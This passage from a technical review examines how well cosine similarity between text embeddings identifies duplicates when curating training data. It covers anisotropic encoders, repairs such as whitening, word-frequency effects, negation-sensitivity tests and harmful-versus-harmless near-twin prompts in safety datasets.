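dominance = maxᵢ Var(uᵢ) / Σⱼ Var(uⱼ)

An encoder counts as crowded if this exceeds 0.01, and as well spread otherwise. Nine were crowded and ten well spread.

The best alternative formula beat cosine by an average of 0.001 on the well-spread encoders, which is effectively zero, and by 0.055 on the crowded ones. Choosing the best of several formulas after the fact could have inflated the larger gain, but a single formula that compares the rank order of the entries gained 0.053. Ranks help because a very large entry counts only as the largest of 768, regardless of its size. Formulas that add up absolute differences, such as Manhattan distance, also beat cosine because they don't square the large entries.

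Dominance predicted the gain across the 19 encoders with a rank correlation of 0.86. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an outlier with 41% of its variance in one entry. Other explanations did worse. Size was not the cause, since two encoders with 7 billion parameters gained 0.067 and 0.004. Scaling all vectors to length 1 made almost no difference. Cosine also did badly on the encoders with high dominance, but dominance still predicted the gain after Parupudi controlled for cosine's accuracy.

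Parupudi then tested the suspected cause by removing the top ten principal directions, which are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. This raised cosine's average correlation on the crowded encoders from 0.324 to 0.417 and cut the advantage of the best alternative by 87%, while removing ten random directions cut it by only 10%. The result is good evidence that the dominant directions are responsible, but not proof, because removing a direction also removes any useful information in it. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, so the top directions did carry useful information there.

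Dominance and the average cosine of random pairs measure different things, and an encoder can be high on one and low on the other:

| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.411 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 0.150 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 0.026 |
| multilingual BERT | 0.445 | 0.005 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.002 |

E5-large is close to the constant-offset case derived above. Random pairs of texts have a cosine similarity of about 0.7, so a cut-off taken from another encoder would be badly wrong, but the scores still rank texts reliably, and no other similarity formula ranks them better. With GPT-2, both the cut-off and the ranking are wrong.

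Eight of the nine crowded encoders were language models without any training for comparing texts, and nine of the ten well-spread ones had such training. The alternatives helped E5-Mistral, which was crowded despite this training, but not multilingual BERT, which was well spread without it. This suggests measuring an encoder's geometry instead of relying on how its developers trained it, although the evidence is only two encoders, both fairly near the dividing line.

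Whether E5-Mistral is an exception may also depend on its prompt. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts with several encoders and measured IsoScore, which is near 1 when embeddings spread evenly and near 0 when they concentrate. E5-Mistral's IsoScore was 0.006 with classification or clustering prompts and 0.044 with prompts for sentence similarity. The concentration did not hurt sorting texts into broad groups. One encoder, gte-Qwen2, classified texts about as well with its first two dimensions as E5-large did with all 1,024. Deduplication depends on fine differences, and similarity tasks lost accuracy much sooner when Tsukagoshi and Sasano removed dimensions. A developer who writes a clustering prompt because the pipeline begins with k-means may therefore be choosing the worse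 setting for the similarity comparison that follows.

In Parupudi's results, none of the other 18 formulas did noticeably better than cosine similarity on the well-spread encoders, which include all but one of those trained to measure similarity. This is strong evidence against the claim that cosine similarity is unreliable in general. However, the original text version of *SemDeDup* used the raw hidden state of a small language model, the type of vector most at risk of distortion. Replacing such an encoder helps far more than replacing the formula. Cosine's average correlation was 0.324 on crowded encoders and 0.602 on well-spread ones, a gap about five times as large as the gain from switching formulas.

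The study has limits that matter for safety data. Its texts are short and mostly English, and Spearman correlation depends only on order, so it can't show whether a fixed cut-off is right. Cosine can also be inaccurate even when it is the best available formula. On well-spread encoders, its correlation was 0.86 on one set of human similarity ratings but only 0.24 on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with scrambled words, where many pairs look alike but differ in meaning.

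### Repairs to the embedding space

The simplest repair is to subtract the average embedding μ from each embedding and rescale the result to length 1. In the idealised case above, this removes the term a² and brings the similarity of 0.88 back to 0.7, so a developer who applies it has to choose a new cut-off. Ren and colleagues preferred a variant that removes only each embedding's component along μ, because it is less sensitive to errors in estimating μ.

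Mu and Viswanath's method subtracts the mean and then removes the top few principal directions. *Beyond coauthorship* combined this with rescaling every entry to equal variance, and the median cosine between papers fell from 0.833 to −0.010. Most of this drop probably came from subtracting the mean, although the paper attributes most of it to removing one top direction. Subtracting the mean brings the average similarity close to 0 by itself, and Ren and colleagues found that the top direction left after subtraction was nearly perpendicular to the mean on three of five encoders.

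Whitening goes further and gives every direction the same variance. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) writes it as

ê = (e − m) U D^(−1/2)

where m is the mean, the columns of U are the principal directions and D holds the variance along each. Dividing by the square root of the variance shrinks the dominant directions and stretches the weak ones. If a weak direction holds mostly noise, whitening amplifies the noise. It also needs plenty of data. An encoder with 4,096 entries has 4,096 principal directions, and a safety dataset of 1,000 requests has no variance at all along most of them, so the formula would divide by zero unless the developer dropped those directions first.

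Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, proposed a learned repair called BERT-flow. They trained a second, reversible network to map BERT's sentence embeddings onto a standard Gaussian distribution, a round cloud with no preferred direction. The training maximises

log p(u) = log p_Z(f⁻¹(u)) + log |det ∂f⁻¹/∂u|

where f⁻¹ is the map and p_Z is the density of the Gaussian. The last term accounts for how much the map stretches or squeezes space. The method needs no labels and leaves BERT itself unchanged, and because the map is reversible it discards no information.

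On a standard set of sentence pairs, similarity scores from the smaller version of BERT had a rank correlation of 0.47 with human ratings. Rescaling each embedding entry to mean 0 and variance 1 raised the correlation to 0.55, removing ten top directions to 0.60, a tuned combination of the two to 0.64, and BERT-flow to 0.66. BERT-flow also made the scores depend less on wording. Li and colleagues measured this by correlating similarity with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. The correlation was −0.50 for BERT's original scores, −0.28 with BERT-flow, and −0.25 for the human ratings.

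However, the map's benefit depended on the text Li and colleagues fitted it to. When they used a stronger starting point, the average of BERT's last two layers, fitting the map to the test sentences raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.71. Fitting it to a much larger collection of other sentences left the correlation at 0.59.

Encoders trained for comparison have less to gain. Removing the mean direction improved classification on 29 of the 38 encoders that Ren and colleagues tested and clearly harmed none. But the gains were small, even though the researchers had deliberately added encoders with a large shared part. In a closer comparison of five encoders, removing the mean direction changed the average score by between −0.05 and +0.69 percentage points, with the only loss on all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Full whitening lowered all five scores by 0.6 to 5.2 points.

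Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, found whitening useful for choosing training data. From about 2 million fine-tuning examples they selected 3.5%, taking those most similar to examples of the tasks they cared about, and trained a 16-billion-parameter model on the selection. The averages over four benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, coding and reasoning were:

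| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 2 million examples | 83.25 |
| 3.5%, chosen at random | 82.58 |
| 3.5%, chosen by unrepaired embeddings | 82.60 |
| 3.5%, chosen by whitened embeddings | 83.96 |

Without the repair, choosing by similarity was no better than choosing at random. When Shu and colleagues selected 5% instead, it scored slightly below random, at 82.28 against 82.55. Their results probably differ from those of Ren and colleagues because of the encoders. Shu and colleagues used the hidden states of a language model, where dominant directions are common, while Ren and colleagues used encoders trained for comparison. Shu and colleagues' method can also drop the weakest directions. They did not measure safety behaviour, and they searched for examples close to a target rather than for duplicates, so their results support repairing raw hidden states more than whitening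 safety data in general.

### Common and rare words

Dominant directions can encode word frequency, among other things. Three groups of researchers have studied how word frequency affects similarity, and their findings seem to conflict.

Li and colleagues examined BERT's input vectors, the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each word before it processes a sentence. They grouped words by frequency and measured each vector's length and its distance to its three nearest neighbours. Between the 100 most common words and the rarest group, the average length rose from 0.95 to 1.45 and the average distance from 0.77 to 1.30. They concluded that rare words lie in sparse regions where meaning is poorly defined, and that this could also affect sentence embeddings.

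Much of that difference disappears under cosine similarity, because longer vectors lie further apart even when the angle between them is the same. If a word and its neighbours have the same length L and lie a distance d apart, their cosine is 1 − d²/(2L²). The average lengths and distances give a cosine of about 0.67 for the most common words and 0.60 for the rarest. This rough estimate suggests that the angles differ much less than the distances do.

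Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, trained three types of static word vectors on Wikipedia and averaged the cosine similarity of 500 random word pairs for each combination of word frequencies. Pairs of common words had the highest average. To test whether this was because common words are closer in meaning, they shuffled all the words of Wikipedia at random, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys its contexts, and trained new vectors. Similarity still depended on frequency in all 78 training settings they tried. Words in the shuffled text have only frequency in common, so the pattern must be an artefact of training.

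Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine underestimates how often common words have the same meaning in two sentences. They took about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water", with expert labels for whether the word has the same meaning in both. They computed the cosine between BERT's vectors for the two occurrences and counted the meanings as the same if it was above 0.8, the cut-off that best matched the labels. Among the most common words, the experts judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25% were above the cut-off.

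The effect remained after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of meanings a word has, since common words tend to have more of them. It also remained in a second dataset, which had graded human ratings and pairs of different words. But cosine alone explained 44.3% of the variation in those ratings, and adding frequency raised this only to 44.6%, so a simple correction for frequency would not solve the problem.

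Zhou and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. For each of 39,621 words, they took the vectors of ten occurrences and found the smallest sphere that contained them. More frequent words tended to have larger spheres, with a correlation of 0.62 between frequency and radius. A common word appears in many kinds of sentences, so its vectors spread out, and two of them can lie far apart even when the meaning is the same. Ethayarajh similarly found in 2019 that words such as "the" and "of" were among those whose vectors varied most between sentences.

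Most of the conflict comes from the studies having compared different things:

| Study | Vectors | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | one per word (BERT's input) | a word and its nearest neighbours | rare words lie further from their neighbours |
| Valentini and colleagues | one per word (static) | random pairs of different words | common words have the highest similarity |
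| Zhou and colleagues | one per occurrence (BERT) | words in two sentences, checked against human judgement | cosine is too low for common words |

Common words can lie close together when each word has a single vector, but spread out when each occurrence has its own vector. Zhou and colleagues also compared similarity scores with human judgements, while the other two studies measured only where the vectors lay. Random common words can therefore have a high average similarity while two common words with the same meaning get a score that is too low.

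Training may explain why the vectors of rare words are scattered. Word vectors start out random, and training adjusts a word's vector as the word appears in text. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that most of the less common words still showed traces of their random starting values at the end of training. Only the 100 most common words had lost them entirely. A rare word's vector may therefore contain a random part that is unrelated to the word's meaning and that its synonyms don't share.

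### Slang, technical names and rare spellings

Safety data contain many uncommon words, such as drug slang, names of chemicals and malware, and deliberate misspellings. No published study seems to have directly tested how word frequency affects similarity scores between whole requests on current sentence encoders, so any conclusions about its effect on safety data are inferences.

If the encoder has learned little about a slang term, a request that uses it may get too low a similarity score with the same request in plain words. Deduplication then keeps both, which does little harm and may even help, since the model will receive both phrasings in use. The error matters more for hardness scores based on distance from a cluster centre, where an ordinary request could rank as difficult only because its vocabulary is unusual.

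The opposite error, scoring different requests as near-duplicates, is more worrying. Two questions about storing different chemicals, for instance, may share a sentence frame and differ only in a technical name. If the encoder represents both names poorly, the shared frame could determine most of the score, and deduplication would delete one of the questions. Suppose an encoder averaged its word vectors, and all the words had perpendicular vectors of equal length. Two eight-word requests that differ in one word would then have a cosine of 7/8, or 0.875, which is above many published cut-offs. If the two differing words had vectors 1.45 times as long as the others, the cosine would fall to 0.77. Neither number is a prediction, because real encoders mix information between words before they average. But rare words could raise or lower the score, depending on how much weight the encoder gives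 them. An encoder may also break rare spellings into fragments, which complicates the effect further.

The nearest evidence on more recent encoders concerns names of people and places. *What is in a name?* (2025) first compares three short stories. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scored the pair with similar names higher than the pair with similar plots, 0.83 against 0.76, and the larger version of the encoder gave similar results. Names therefore had too much influence on the similarity scores. The paper proposes replacing names before embedding the text. This could work for the people mentioned in a harmful request, but it would be dangerous for the names of chemicals, because the name may be the only difference between one request and another.

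Current language models are still sensitive to word frequency in other ways. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) used sentence pairs with controlled word frequencies and measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence. Probability fell steadily as the words became rarer, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 in every model. These results measure prediction rather than embedding similarity, and an encoder built from such a model might lose the sensitivity when its developers train it on matching pairs. A researcher could use the same design to test encoders directly by replacing ordinary words in a set of requests with rarer synonyms, asking people whether the meaning had changed, and checking whether the cosine fell even where they saw no difference.

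## Controlled tests with rewordings and reversals of meaning

Two texts can get a high similarity score because they have the same meaning, or only because they share most of their words. To tell these cases apart, researchers use sentence pairs that they already know to match or differ in meaning. These are either rewordings, which keep the meaning in different words, or reversals, in which a small edit changes or inverts the meaning.

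### Why ordinary tests mislead

People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. "Lock the door before you leave" and "Unlock the door before you leave" share five of their seven distinct words, for a Jaccard index of 0.71. "Never go out without securing the entrance" means much the same as the first sentence but shares only "the" with it, for an index of 0.08. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports similar averages, about 0.72 for naturally written reversals and 0.06 for full restatements.

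If reversals of meaning score as more similar to the original sentences than restatements do, the test does not show whether the encoder is unable to represent the difference in meaning or represents it but gives more weight to the wording.

In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2019), Blagec, Xu and colleagues paired sentences from medical papers with versions that were negated or contained an antonym. They compared these contradictory pairs with pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. All six embedding models gave the contradictory pairs a higher average similarity than the similar pairs. One model, sent2vec, averaged 0.967 for the 13 negated pairs, 0.983 for the 7 antonym pairs and only 0.706 for the 11 similar pairs. Blagec and colleagues did not match the groups for wording. The scores are good evidence that contradictory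 sentences can have a very high cosine similarity, but they don't show that the models contain no information about negation.

Antonyms are hard for another reason: they occur in the same contexts. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a study of Turkish synonyms, cites earlier research in which pairs like "hot" and "cold" scored as high as real synonyms, and notes that the problem persists in newer encoders.

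### Holding the wording fixed

Frias built a set of pairs in which overlap and meaning vary independently. Each starting sentence, or anchor, has four partners:

| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | light rewording | full restatement |
| Opposite decision | minimal reversal | reversal in fresh words |

"Decision" here means what the sentence claims or instructs. In one task, each pair is two hypotheses that make the same claim or different claims. In the other, each pair is an instruction and a rewrite that keeps or breaks a constraint. The two tasks have 10 anchors each and 80 pairs in total. Frias matched the overlap without running any encoder, so that no encoder's scores could influence the choice of pairs. He then tested nine configurations of seven encoders.

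The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a random same-decision pair has a higher similarity than a random opposite-decision pair. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every opposite-decision pair has a higher similarity than every same-decision pair.

Frias first imitated an ordinary test by using only the minimal reversals and the full restatements, 10 of each per task. This gives 100 comparisons for each configuration and task. In 13 of the 18 cases the AUROC was 0.000, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every restatement. In the other five it was at most 0.040. The same configurations did much better when Frias compared only pairs with similar overlap:

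| Comparison | AUROC across the nine configurations |
|---|---|
| Full restatements against minimal reversals | 0.000–0.040 |
| Same against opposite decision, at similar overlap | 0.440–0.815 |
| High against low overlap, with the same decision | 0.975–1.000 |

The last row shows how strongly wording affects the scores, although its values depend on how far apart Frias set the two levels of overlap. With a narrower gap, they fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

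The two strongest encoders, from the BGE and mxbai families, separated minimal reversals from light rewordings with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, so their embeddings contain information about the decision. Frias at first believed they did not, because reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. But those comparisons set high-overlap reversals against low-overlap restatements. At equal overlap, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons.

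The balanced test shows what an encoder can do under fair conditions. The unbalanced result may better predict a deduplication filter's errors, because the filter receives texts as people or language models wrote them, without balancing.

A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable cut-off. The best cut-off for high-overlap pairs differed from the best one for low-overlap pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, and the cosine alone is not enough to determine which kind a pair is. Frias also tried five cut-offs used or recommended for existing software, from 0.30 to 0.95. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on same-decision and opposite-decision pairs, had a median of 0.525, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and never exceeded 0.700.

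The exact values are uncertain because each cell had only 10 pairs. The best AUROC, 0.900, had a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons between minimal reversals and light rewordings were clearly better than chance. One language model wrote all the pairs as short software or clinical instructions, and one person labelled them. The inversion in the unbalanced test is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002), but how often it occurs in other kinds of text is unknown.

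### Similarity cut-offs in working software

Frias also tested a check already running in an AI agent system. The check was meant to stop rewritten instructions from drifting away from the originals, and it raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two versions fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 edits that broke the meaning. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in an instruction about participants with chest tightness, and the two versions had a cosine of 0.9608. With that encoder, a deduplication filter set at 0.95 or lower would delete one of them as a copy.

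The score of 0 out of 56 partly reflects a badly chosen cut-off. Every edit had a cosine above 0.83, and the check also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, so it flagged nothing. But a stricter cut-off would have helped little. Even when Frias tuned it on the test data, balanced accuracy reached only 0.573 on one set of edits and 0.550 on the other.

Changing a quantity or unit and weakening "must" to "should" both produced lower AUROC than negation. For negation, it was 0.433 and 0.442 on the two sets, slightly below chance. It was 0.160 and 0.067 for changes to a quantity or unit, and 0.000 and 0.125 for weakening "must" to "should". Quantities matter in safety data because a question about a normal dose of a medicine and one about a lethal dose may differ only in a number.

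The closest match to semantic deduplication was a filter in LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models. The filter removes a document if its cosine similarity with another is above 0.95. On Frias's pairs, it removed the document that disagreed with the other 20% to 90% of the time. These percentages don't estimate losses in practice because they come from test pairs, not a developer's real collection. When the most similar pairs were selected without a fixed cut-off, 20% to 40% of them were still wrong. That result is relevant to pipelines such as the one in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, which repeatedly delete from the closest pair until a target size remains.

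Frias then tried three repairs on two sets of edits. The second set came from a separate session that had no access to the first set or the code. In the table, 0.5 is chance level, and the figures in the last row are AUROCs.

| Repair | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the mxbai encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine cosine with the Jaccard index | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use a model trained to detect contradiction | 0.831 | 0.533 |

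Switching encoders failed because overlap in wording varied along with meaning in these edits, whereas mxbai had done well when overlap was matched. The second repair was meant to correct for this, and a developer who tested it only on the first set would have adopted it. But it relied on a relation between wording and meaning that did not hold in the second set, where faithful rewrites had a Jaccard index of 0.06 to 0.79, compared with 0.11 to 0.50 in the first.

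### How training affects sensitivity to reversals

*Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) tested far more encoders, about 60, on pairs that nearly all have high overlap. Each of 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments was paired with six altered versions. Four replaced one word with a synonym, an antonym, a typo or a random word, and two negated the sentence. The paper compared average similarities after subtracting the effect of anisotropy.

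The scores depended most on the encoder's training pairs. Encoders trained on questions and answers gave negations high similarity scores, presumably because a negated answer still answers the question. Most encoders trained on paraphrases gave negations and antonyms low scores. Their training data included pairs labelled as contradictions, so training had moved the embeddings of such sentences apart.

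A third group of encoders had been trained on 1.17 billion pairs of every available kind, only 0.24% of them from datasets with contradiction labels. Most of these encoders scored a sentence's negation as more similar to the original than a version with one word replaced by a synonym. The encoder used in *AprielGuard* and *STAR-1*, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was trained this way, hence the "all" in its name. Reddit comments differ from harmful requests, but the result is a good reason to test that encoder on negated requests before using it to delete any.

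Standard benchmark scores would not reveal the problem. Chiang and colleagues found encoders whose average benchmark scores differed by less than 0.2 points but which behaved very differently on their new set of pairs. Pairs in the standard benchmarks share far fewer words, with overlap scores of 56 to 61 out of 100, compared with 93 in the new set.

If training causes the weakness, more training might repair it. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had a language model write four negated versions and two hedged versions (which add doubt with words like "probably") of each of about 31,000 sentences. They then trained the encoder MPNet to place each sentence near its hedged versions and far from its negated ones. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the cosine between "Global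 warming is real" and a sentence affirming it rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

| Test | MPNet | After negation training |
|---|---|---|
| Four negation benchmarks, average | 32.13 | 54.17 |
| 56 general datasets, average | 58.79 | 57.14 |
| Retrieval | 43.10 | 35.75 |
| Clustering | 43.69 | 36.88 |

Each item in one of the negation benchmarks has two documents and two opposite queries, and an encoder gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. MPNet originally succeeded 8% of the time, because an encoder that gives little weight to the negation tends to rank the same document first for both queries. After training, MPNet succeeded 41% of the time.

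The general average hides losses that matter for deduplication. The usual recipe begins by clustering the dataset, and clustering became noticeably worse.

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, found a similar trade-off with four encoders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They added training pairs that differ in a negation, in word order or in a spatial relation. This lowered the cosine similarity of negated and spatially reversed pairs, but did not cleanly separate pairs with swapped roles, such as "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Retrieval became 8–9% worse on the three small encoders and 40% worse on a larger one. Training took about four minutes per configuration, so a longer or better-balanced run might harm retrieval less. A developer who uses an encoder only to find duplicates could also accept some loss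 in retrieval.

Ralev and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the trade-off, adapted from work on image–text encoders. If a text must stay close to each of the concepts it contains, its best position is roughly their normalised sum:

e(x₁x₂) ≈ (e(x₁) + e(x₂)) / ‖e(x₁) + e(x₂)‖

A sum is the same in either order, so it loses information about who did what to whom. Real encoders only approximate a sum, and the argument for text is informal, but it explains why word order is hard to capture with one vector and a cosine.

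An embedding can encode negation even when negation barely changes the similarity score. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how adding "not" changed the text embeddings of an image–text model. The change had a fairly consistent direction across concepts and was about 31% as long as the embedding. If both embeddings have length 1, a change of that size leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.95. A classifier could learn to detect that direction, but a similarity cut-off of 0.9 would treat the original and negated texts as duplicates.

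### Rewordings generated at test time

The opposite error, scoring texts with the same meaning too low, leads to missed duplicates. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, tested encoders on rewordings by having the language model Gemma 3 rewrite standard benchmark texts during the evaluation. They ran the test six times on 20 datasets covering 25 languages, with five encoders in English. The rewrites changed most of the words, and four language models scored them 4.2 to 4.7 out of 5 for keeping the meaning.

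On nine English similarity datasets, the average score fell by 3.9 points, from about 80 to 76. The average fall was 2.7 points across all seven kinds of English task and 1.2 points on the multilingual datasets. The average score did not fall on the dataset with by far the longest texts, which averaged 461 words. This may be because one changed word has little weight in a long text, but many safety prompts are short.

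Small encoders did not lose unusually many points. Among three versions of the Qwen3 encoder, the one with 0.6 billion parameters lost 4.2 points and the one with 8 billion lost 5.0. EmbeddingGemma, now NVIDIA's default for semantic deduplication, lost the least on the English similarity datasets, 1.7 points, but it had the lowest score both before and after the drop.

These figures measure lost ranking quality. On the similarity datasets, the score is a rank correlation with human ratings, like Parupudi's, so it depends only on the order of the pairs. Suppose rewording lowers the cosines of three pairs from 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40. The order and the benchmark score stay the same, but a filter with a cut-off of 0.75 would find two duplicates before the rewording and none after. PTEB also never reports the cosine between a text and its rewording, which a deduplication filter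 would compare with its cut-off. A fall of 3.9 points is therefore a poor guide to how many duplicates a given cut-off would miss.

Some of the fall may also come from imperfect rewrites. Frank and Afli had people check the rewrites in eight languages, but not in English. The average rating across those eight languages was 4.05 out of 5, and 13% of the Hausa pairs received a zero.

### Rewordings that change a model's answer

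The main concern in choosing training data is whether a model responds to two texts in the same way. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested this on models that answer questions about chest X-rays, using 26,850 questions with 92,856 rewordings. Depending on the model and dataset, between 3% and 37% of rewordings changed the model's yes-or-no answer.

To keep only faithful rewordings, Sadanandan and Behzadan filtered pairs by embedding similarity, with a cut-off of 0.90 chosen after inspecting 100 pairs. Their encoder was BioClinicalBERT, a medical-text model that was not trained to compare sentences. Similarity scores from such models may be a poor measure of equivalence. *No means ‘No’* found cosines of about 0.99 between sentences and their negations with three related biomedical models. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore added a rule to remove pairs with mismatched negation and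 used a language model as a further check.

Among the pairs that passed the embedding filter, those where the answer changed had an average cosine of 0.966, compared with 0.969 for the rest. The correlation between similarity and changed answers was −0.09, so similarity accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The type of rewording mattered far more:

| Type of rewording | Average distance from the original | Share with a changed answer |
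|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.237 | 7.7% |
| Scope or quantity words | 0.229 | 10.4% |
| More or less specific | 0.250 | 7.2% |
| Sentence structure | 0.253 | 8.3% |
| Negation patterns | 0.274 | 39.4% |

The rewordings that caused the most failures were also the least similar to the original, so a stricter similarity filter would exclude more of the cases on which models fail. A developer who raises the cut-off to be safe when filtering generated rewordings could end up with an easier and less useful dataset. However, the language-model judge rated 93% of the negation-pattern rewordings in the last row as not equivalent to the original, so some of the changed answers there may have been correct responses to a changed question.

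The study is also relevant to deduplication, which removes pairs above the cut-off rather than below it. Sadanandan and Behzadan gathered 158 pairs for closer analysis, all with a cosine above 0.95, to which one model, MedGemma 4B, gave opposite answers. A filter set at 0.95 would mark each pair as redundant and could wrongly remove one of the questions from a training set, since the model had not learned to treat the two alike.

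### Harmful requests and their harmless near-twins

A safety dataset often needs both a harmful request and a harmless one that closely resembles it, so that the model learns where the boundary lies. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, measured how similar such near-twins look to 11 encoders. They asked GPT-4 to turn each of 939 harmful prompts into five safe ones by changing a small part, and recorded the similarity of the closest. To make encoders comparable, they rescaled the cosines to remove the effect of anisotropy, so that 0 is the average for random prompts. Undoing this step gives the average raw cosine, which is what a cut-off applies to:

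| Encoder | Random pairs | Near-twins, normalised | Near-twins, raw cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| SBERT-all | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| LLM2vec-Mistral | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| LLM2vec-Llama3 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Sentence-T5, largest | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Sentence-T5, smallest | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

With five of these six encoders, the average similarity between near-twins is above the 0.7 cut-off used for *AprielGuard* and *STAR-1*. SBERT-all had the same broad kind of training as the encoder in those pipelines. A cut-off of 0.95 would keep the average pair with all six encoders. These figures may understate the danger, because GPT-4 often changed more than it was told to. In one example, it turned a question about causing pain into one about helping someone in pain feel better, replacing most of the words.

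Kim and colleagues also used XSTest, which pairs each safe prompt that looks unsafe with an unsafe one. The similarity within a pair depended on how the two prompts differed. Pairs based on figurative language had an average normalised similarity of 0.36, and pairs based on words with two meanings had 0.42, so the encoders separated these fairly well despite the shared wording. Pairs that differed in context were harder to separate and averaged 0.59. In one of these, both prompts are about how to steal a car, but only one names a video game. Questions about history had the highest average, 0.64. A typical pair is a question about why Hitler attacked Poland and another about why he was right to.

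Training on contradictions did not help the SimCSE encoder separate harmful requests from their harmless near-twins. Near-twin similarity was 0.73 in the version trained with contradictions and 0.68 in the version trained without them. Near-twins usually don't contradict each other, so negation training may not solve this problem. Larger versions of Sentence-T5 did separate near-twins better, with normalised similarity falling from 0.68 to 0.60.

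Kim and colleagues had no faithful rewordings of the same prompts for comparison, so their results don't show whether some cut-off could remove true duplicates and keep the near-twins. A developer could find out with Frias's design, by taking a few dozen requests from the dataset, writing a light rewording, a full restatement and a harmless near-twin of each, and checking which pairs the planned cut-off would merge. Someone other than the person who tunes the filter should write the pairs, because Frias's repairs failed on separately written text.

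The pairs that are hardest for encoders to separate are also useful in training. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained models on pairs of prompts about the same event or institution, one asking for a factual explanation and the other for advocacy or persuasion. Adding these pairs sharply reduced wrongful refusals, while refusals of the harmful prompts stayed high. The history questions, where Kim and colleagues found the highest similarity, contain the same contrast.

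Comparing only examples with the same intended answer would protect such pairs, since a request the model should refuse could no longer displace one it should answer. It would not protect two harmful requests that differ in a substance or a quantity. For those, Ralev and colleagues suggest using cosine similarity only to find candidates, then having a second model compare the two texts word by word. In their tests, a small model trained for this comparison separated near-misses much better than cosine similarity did. However, the contradiction detector that Frias tried also processed both texts together, and it did no better than chance on the separately written edits.

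## How often a high similarity score marks a true duplicate

Researchers who write their own test pairs choose what share are true duplicates, often half. In a real dataset that share can be tiny, so a filter that does well on a balanced test can still flag mostly non-duplicates. To measure how often a high score marks a true duplicate, someone has to take pairs from real data and judge which ones are duplicates.

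### Precision, recall and rarity

Precision is the share of the pairs a filter flags that are true duplicates. Recall is the share of the true duplicates that it flags:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of duplicate pairs the filter flags, FP is the number of other pairs it flags, and FN is the number of duplicate pairs it misses. When precision is low, the filter removes examples that should stay, and when recall is low, it leaves duplicates in the data, provided the judge labels two examples as duplicates exactly when the trained model would learn the same thing from both.

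Suppose 4 in 10,000 candidates are true duplicates, and a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Both filter rates are invented. Among 10,000 candidates, the filter flags 3.6 duplicates and about 100 other texts, so about 3.5% of the flagged texts are duplicates. To raise that share to 78% while still catching 90% of the duplicates, the filter could wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000 of the other texts.

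Duplicate pairs are rare in many datasets because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. A dataset of 10,000 requests has about 50 million pairs. If every request has exactly one duplicate, only 5,000 pairs, or about 1 in 10,000, are duplicates. Clustering the requests first removes many unrelated pairs, but the remaining pairs are more alike and so harder to judge.

Small error rates also add up for each text. If a filter wrongly flags a share f of unrelated pairs, and the errors are independent, a text compared with N others has at least one false match with probability

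1 − (1 − f)^N

With f at 1 in 10,000, this is about 10% for a dataset of 1,000 texts and 63% for one of 10,000. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* describes a related pattern in web documents, where more documents had a neighbour above any given cut-off in larger samples. Nobody checked which of those neighbours were true duplicates.

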